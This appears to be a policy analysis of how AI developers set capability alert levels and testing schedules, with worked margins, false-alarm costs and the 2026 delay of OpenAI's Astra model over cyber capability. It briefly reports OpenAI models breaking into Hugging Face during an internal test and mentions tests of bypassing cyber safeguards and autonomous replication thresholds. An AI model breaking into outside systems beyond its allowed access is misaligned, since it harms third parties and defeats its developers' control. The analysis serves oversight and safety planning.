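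| Trigger for safeguards | Direct tests | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index alone, high cutoff | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Direct test of every model | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Low index cutoff, then direct test | 30 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus direct tests of 5 models trained heavily on hazardous subjects | 35 | 1 | 2.5 |

The five extra models in the last row include the specialised one. That scheme catches at least as many dangerous models as universal testing, with about a third of the tests and fewer false alarms. The saving depends on many models being far below the alert level. Nearly all of a leading developer's new models would pass the first stage and be tested anyway, so the general measure is more useful to that developer for deciding when to test during training.

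OpenAI's process also has two stages, but both concern the hazard itself. OpenAI first runs automated tests, choosing in advance the scores that would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Experts then examine the model more thoroughly. OpenAI notes that a low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it.

Morris and colleagues propose tracking both the general floor of a model's abilities and the spikes above it. Companies' frameworks focus on spikes, but a rising floor makes new spikes more likely. A developer could apply this by running all its hazard tests when the floor rises by a set amount, and a single domain's tests when a score in that domain is well above what the general index predicts.

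Morris and colleagues also suggest that a large change in their jaggedness index between model generations could be an early warning. This seems less useful as a trigger, because the index doesn't identify which skill changed. The index can also fall when risk rises. In their Gemini example, it fell because the weaker skill caught up, and a weak skill that catches up may have been the limiting step of a hazard. They have not tested either idea as a warning system.

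### Working out the margin

Suppose the capability threshold is an eight-hour time horizon. In the worst case, the best model is just below the alert level on the day of the test. The developer will not discover that its models have passed that level until the next test, six months later, and then needs three months to prepare safeguards. Capability therefore has nine months to grow, and the alert level has to allow for all of it:

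alert level = threshold / 2^((testing interval + preparation time) / doubling time)

At 4.7 months per doubling, nine months allows 1.9 doublings, or 3.8-fold growth. The alert level is 8 hours divided by 3.8, or about 2.1 hours. If the doubling time halves to 2.35 months, the same nine months allows 3.8 doublings. This squares the growth factor to about 14 and lowers the alert level to about 34 minutes.

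| Testing interval | Alert level at 8 months per doubling | At 4.7 months | At 2.35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.7 hours | 2.1 hours | 34 minutes |
| Three months | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.4 hours |
| One month | 5.7 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.5 hours |

Cutting a month from the time needed to prepare safeguards helps as much as cutting a month from the testing interval. Even a developer that tested continuously would need an alert level of 5.1 hours at the middle rate, because safeguards take three months to prepare.

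This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the test measures ability perfectly. Developers must also allow for residual spread and other measurement errors. If the errors in the estimated time horizon are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a doubling (an invented figure), a developer who accepts a 5% chance of underestimating the true horizon should subtract another 1.645 × 0.5, or about 0.8, doublings.

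Weak elicitation nearly always understates a model's capability, so it needs a separate allowance. An allowance of one doubling covers an attacker who gets twice the time horizon that the evaluators did. This is not especially cautious, since a larger token budget alone added 1.8 doublings in the Lyptus study of cyber tasks. A developer might also allow for a model that arrives seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Claude Mythos Preview. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that adds 1.5 doublings.

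| Allowance | Doublings | Alert level after this and all earlier allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months of growth | 1.9 | 2.1 hours |
| Measurement error | 0.8 | 72 minutes |
| Weak elicitation | 1.0 | 36 minutes |
| Jump ahead of trend | 1.5 | 13 minutes |

Adding every allowance in full is pessimistic, because independent random errors partly cancel. For example, if growth over the nine months is also uncertain by half a doubling, the two errors combine to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 doublings. The joint allowance is then 1.2 doublings, whereas separate allowances would add up to 1.6.

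Still, the record of 2025 and 2026 supports a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes and would have passed only the lowest alert level in the table, yet Mythos Preview completed AISI's longest tasks less than seven months later. A developer using the two-hour level would have had to detect another model reaching it in between, and would then have had only part of the three months it needed. This is only one case, and it was particularly hard to forecast.

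With a doubling time of 2.35 months and all four allowances, the alert level would be about one minute, which leading models passed long ago. When current models already exceed the calculated level, waiting for an alert no longer helps, and the developer should start preparing safeguards immediately.

### How often to test

Anthropic's early experience shows why frequent testing is difficult. Its first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. The company concluded that testing every three months led to rushed work, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

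The longer interval gives capabilities more time to grow between tests. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow 1.6-fold in three extra months. Adding those months is worthwhile if they let evaluators uncover a time horizon more than 1.6 times as long. That seems plausible for a team that had been skipping basic techniques, but at a doubling time of 2.35 months, the improvement would have to be 2.4-fold. Developers can partly avoid the choice by running automated tests often and thorough tests less often. OpenAI says it built up its automated tests to keep pace with more frequent releases.

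Anthropic's first policy also had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the buffer covers about 9.8 months of progress, close to the nine months in the worked example. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision because its tests could not support confident predictions about how far a model was from a threshold. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. After the cyber jumps of 2026, there is a good case for trying a numerical margin again, even a rough one.

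### What a schedule can miss

Developers often keep training a model after the first tests. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack twice as often as the first. Testing each named model only once would miss such improvements, so developers should retest after a set amount of further training or when they give the model new tools.

A model can also cause harm before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check scheduled just before launch would have come too late. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to internal models, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that a model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. The rule also covers only automated research and misalignment, so it doesn't require an update for cyber misuse.

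Public reports lag further. Anthropic's Risk Reports may describe its models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. Without an extra update, the latest full account could be seven months old. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they would grow 2.8-fold in that time.

After release, users may find better tools and prompts than the evaluators had. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The developer of a closed model can retest it with the new tools and tighten its safeguards. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the original margin has to cover specialised training by others and years of improvements in tools.

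Tests also stop being informative when models reach the top score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

A 20-task test is much better than a saturated one, but it is imprecise. If a model solves 10 of the 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%, so an evaluator could not tell whether the model was above or below an alert level of 50%. Developers should start building a replacement test while models still fail many of the tasks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, longer than its own estimate of the doubling time.

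### Why biology has no single indicator

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, such as the one AISI built for its 32-step attack. It lets evaluators test a whole attack, repeat it under the same conditions and compare many models. Biology has no equivalent, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a threshold for biology.

One obstacle is that companies define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people, which a test of the model alone can't measure. OpenAI's middle tier concerns help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns help to well-funded teams, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A trial with novices reveals little about teams of experts. Even the 2025 laboratory trial does not quite match OpenAI's definition, because its comparison group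 used the internet of 2025 rather than the tools of 2021.

Safety and time also limit testing. Researchers can attack a simulated network from start to finish, but in biology they have to use harmless substitutes and test only some of the stages. A trial that takes more than a year, as the 2025 one did, can't be the trigger in a six-month schedule, but it can help show whether quicker tests are reliable.

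A developer needs several biological indicators, such as written tests, partial progress on computer-based tasks and expert judgment, any one of which can trigger action. It should also start preparing safeguards at the alert level, without waiting for a decisive test. OpenAI did something like this in June 2025. As its models approached the High level in biology, it expanded testing, consulted outside experts and strengthened its safeguards.

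### The problem of false alarms

Low alert levels will cause many false alarms. Suppose an alert level flags 20 models in a year and only one turns out to need new safeguards. Staff may reasonably start to treat every alert as a formality, including the one that matters, and executives may raise the alert level or abandon it.

The closest real example is Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that reaching the level it had originally set would not justify stronger safeguards. It kept that level but made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation instead.

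A developer can accept many false alerts if each one leads only to more testing. Suppose a full round of tests costs $200,000 and a missed warning costs $20 million in emergency work and delays (both figures are invented). Testing after every alert is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 100 alerts is correct. The developer can make the extra tests automatic so that staff don't start ignoring the alerts.

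Safeguards are much more expensive than tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Stricter filters also block some legitimate work. Adding safeguards should therefore require stronger evidence than running another test, except in fields such as biology, where a decisive test would take too long.

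An early alarm also isn't necessarily false. An alert level designed to give nine months' warning should go off before any model is dangerous, so the fair test is whether a model crosses the threshold within the following nine months. Developers could publish how often this happens and commit in advance to a rule for changing the alert level. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a developer changed the level to correct an error or because of commercial pressure. Stelling and colleagues found this problem when companies revised their frameworks without explaining why.

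The objection is strongest when every new model sets off the alert, because the alert then adds no information and it is simpler to make the precaution routine. A December 2025 news brief, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

Anthropic did something similar for its automated research threshold. It was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Once a precaution is routine, the developer needs a new alert level for the next threshold up.

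### A capability that OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened safeguards on an unreleased model, Astra, before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that after several days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, expanded monitoring and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

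OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The break-in contributed to these delays, so they do not show what effect the Astra results alone would have had.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning.

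The precaution was justified in this case. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the delay as responsible, but AISI's results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's view of the model's abilities. However, the alert came late for an early warning. Astra may already have crossed the threshold by then, so OpenAI had no margin left and had to delay to gain time.

OpenAI had also been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, so a less prepared company might have needed much longer than 27 days. Even OpenAI had to work out part of its response during the event. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

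Anthropic has since used delay in the same way. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Delaying a release can make up for a margin that was too small, but it does not protect against what a model might do inside the company or slow other developers. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated in July, a delay by one leading company gives defenders a few extra months at most.
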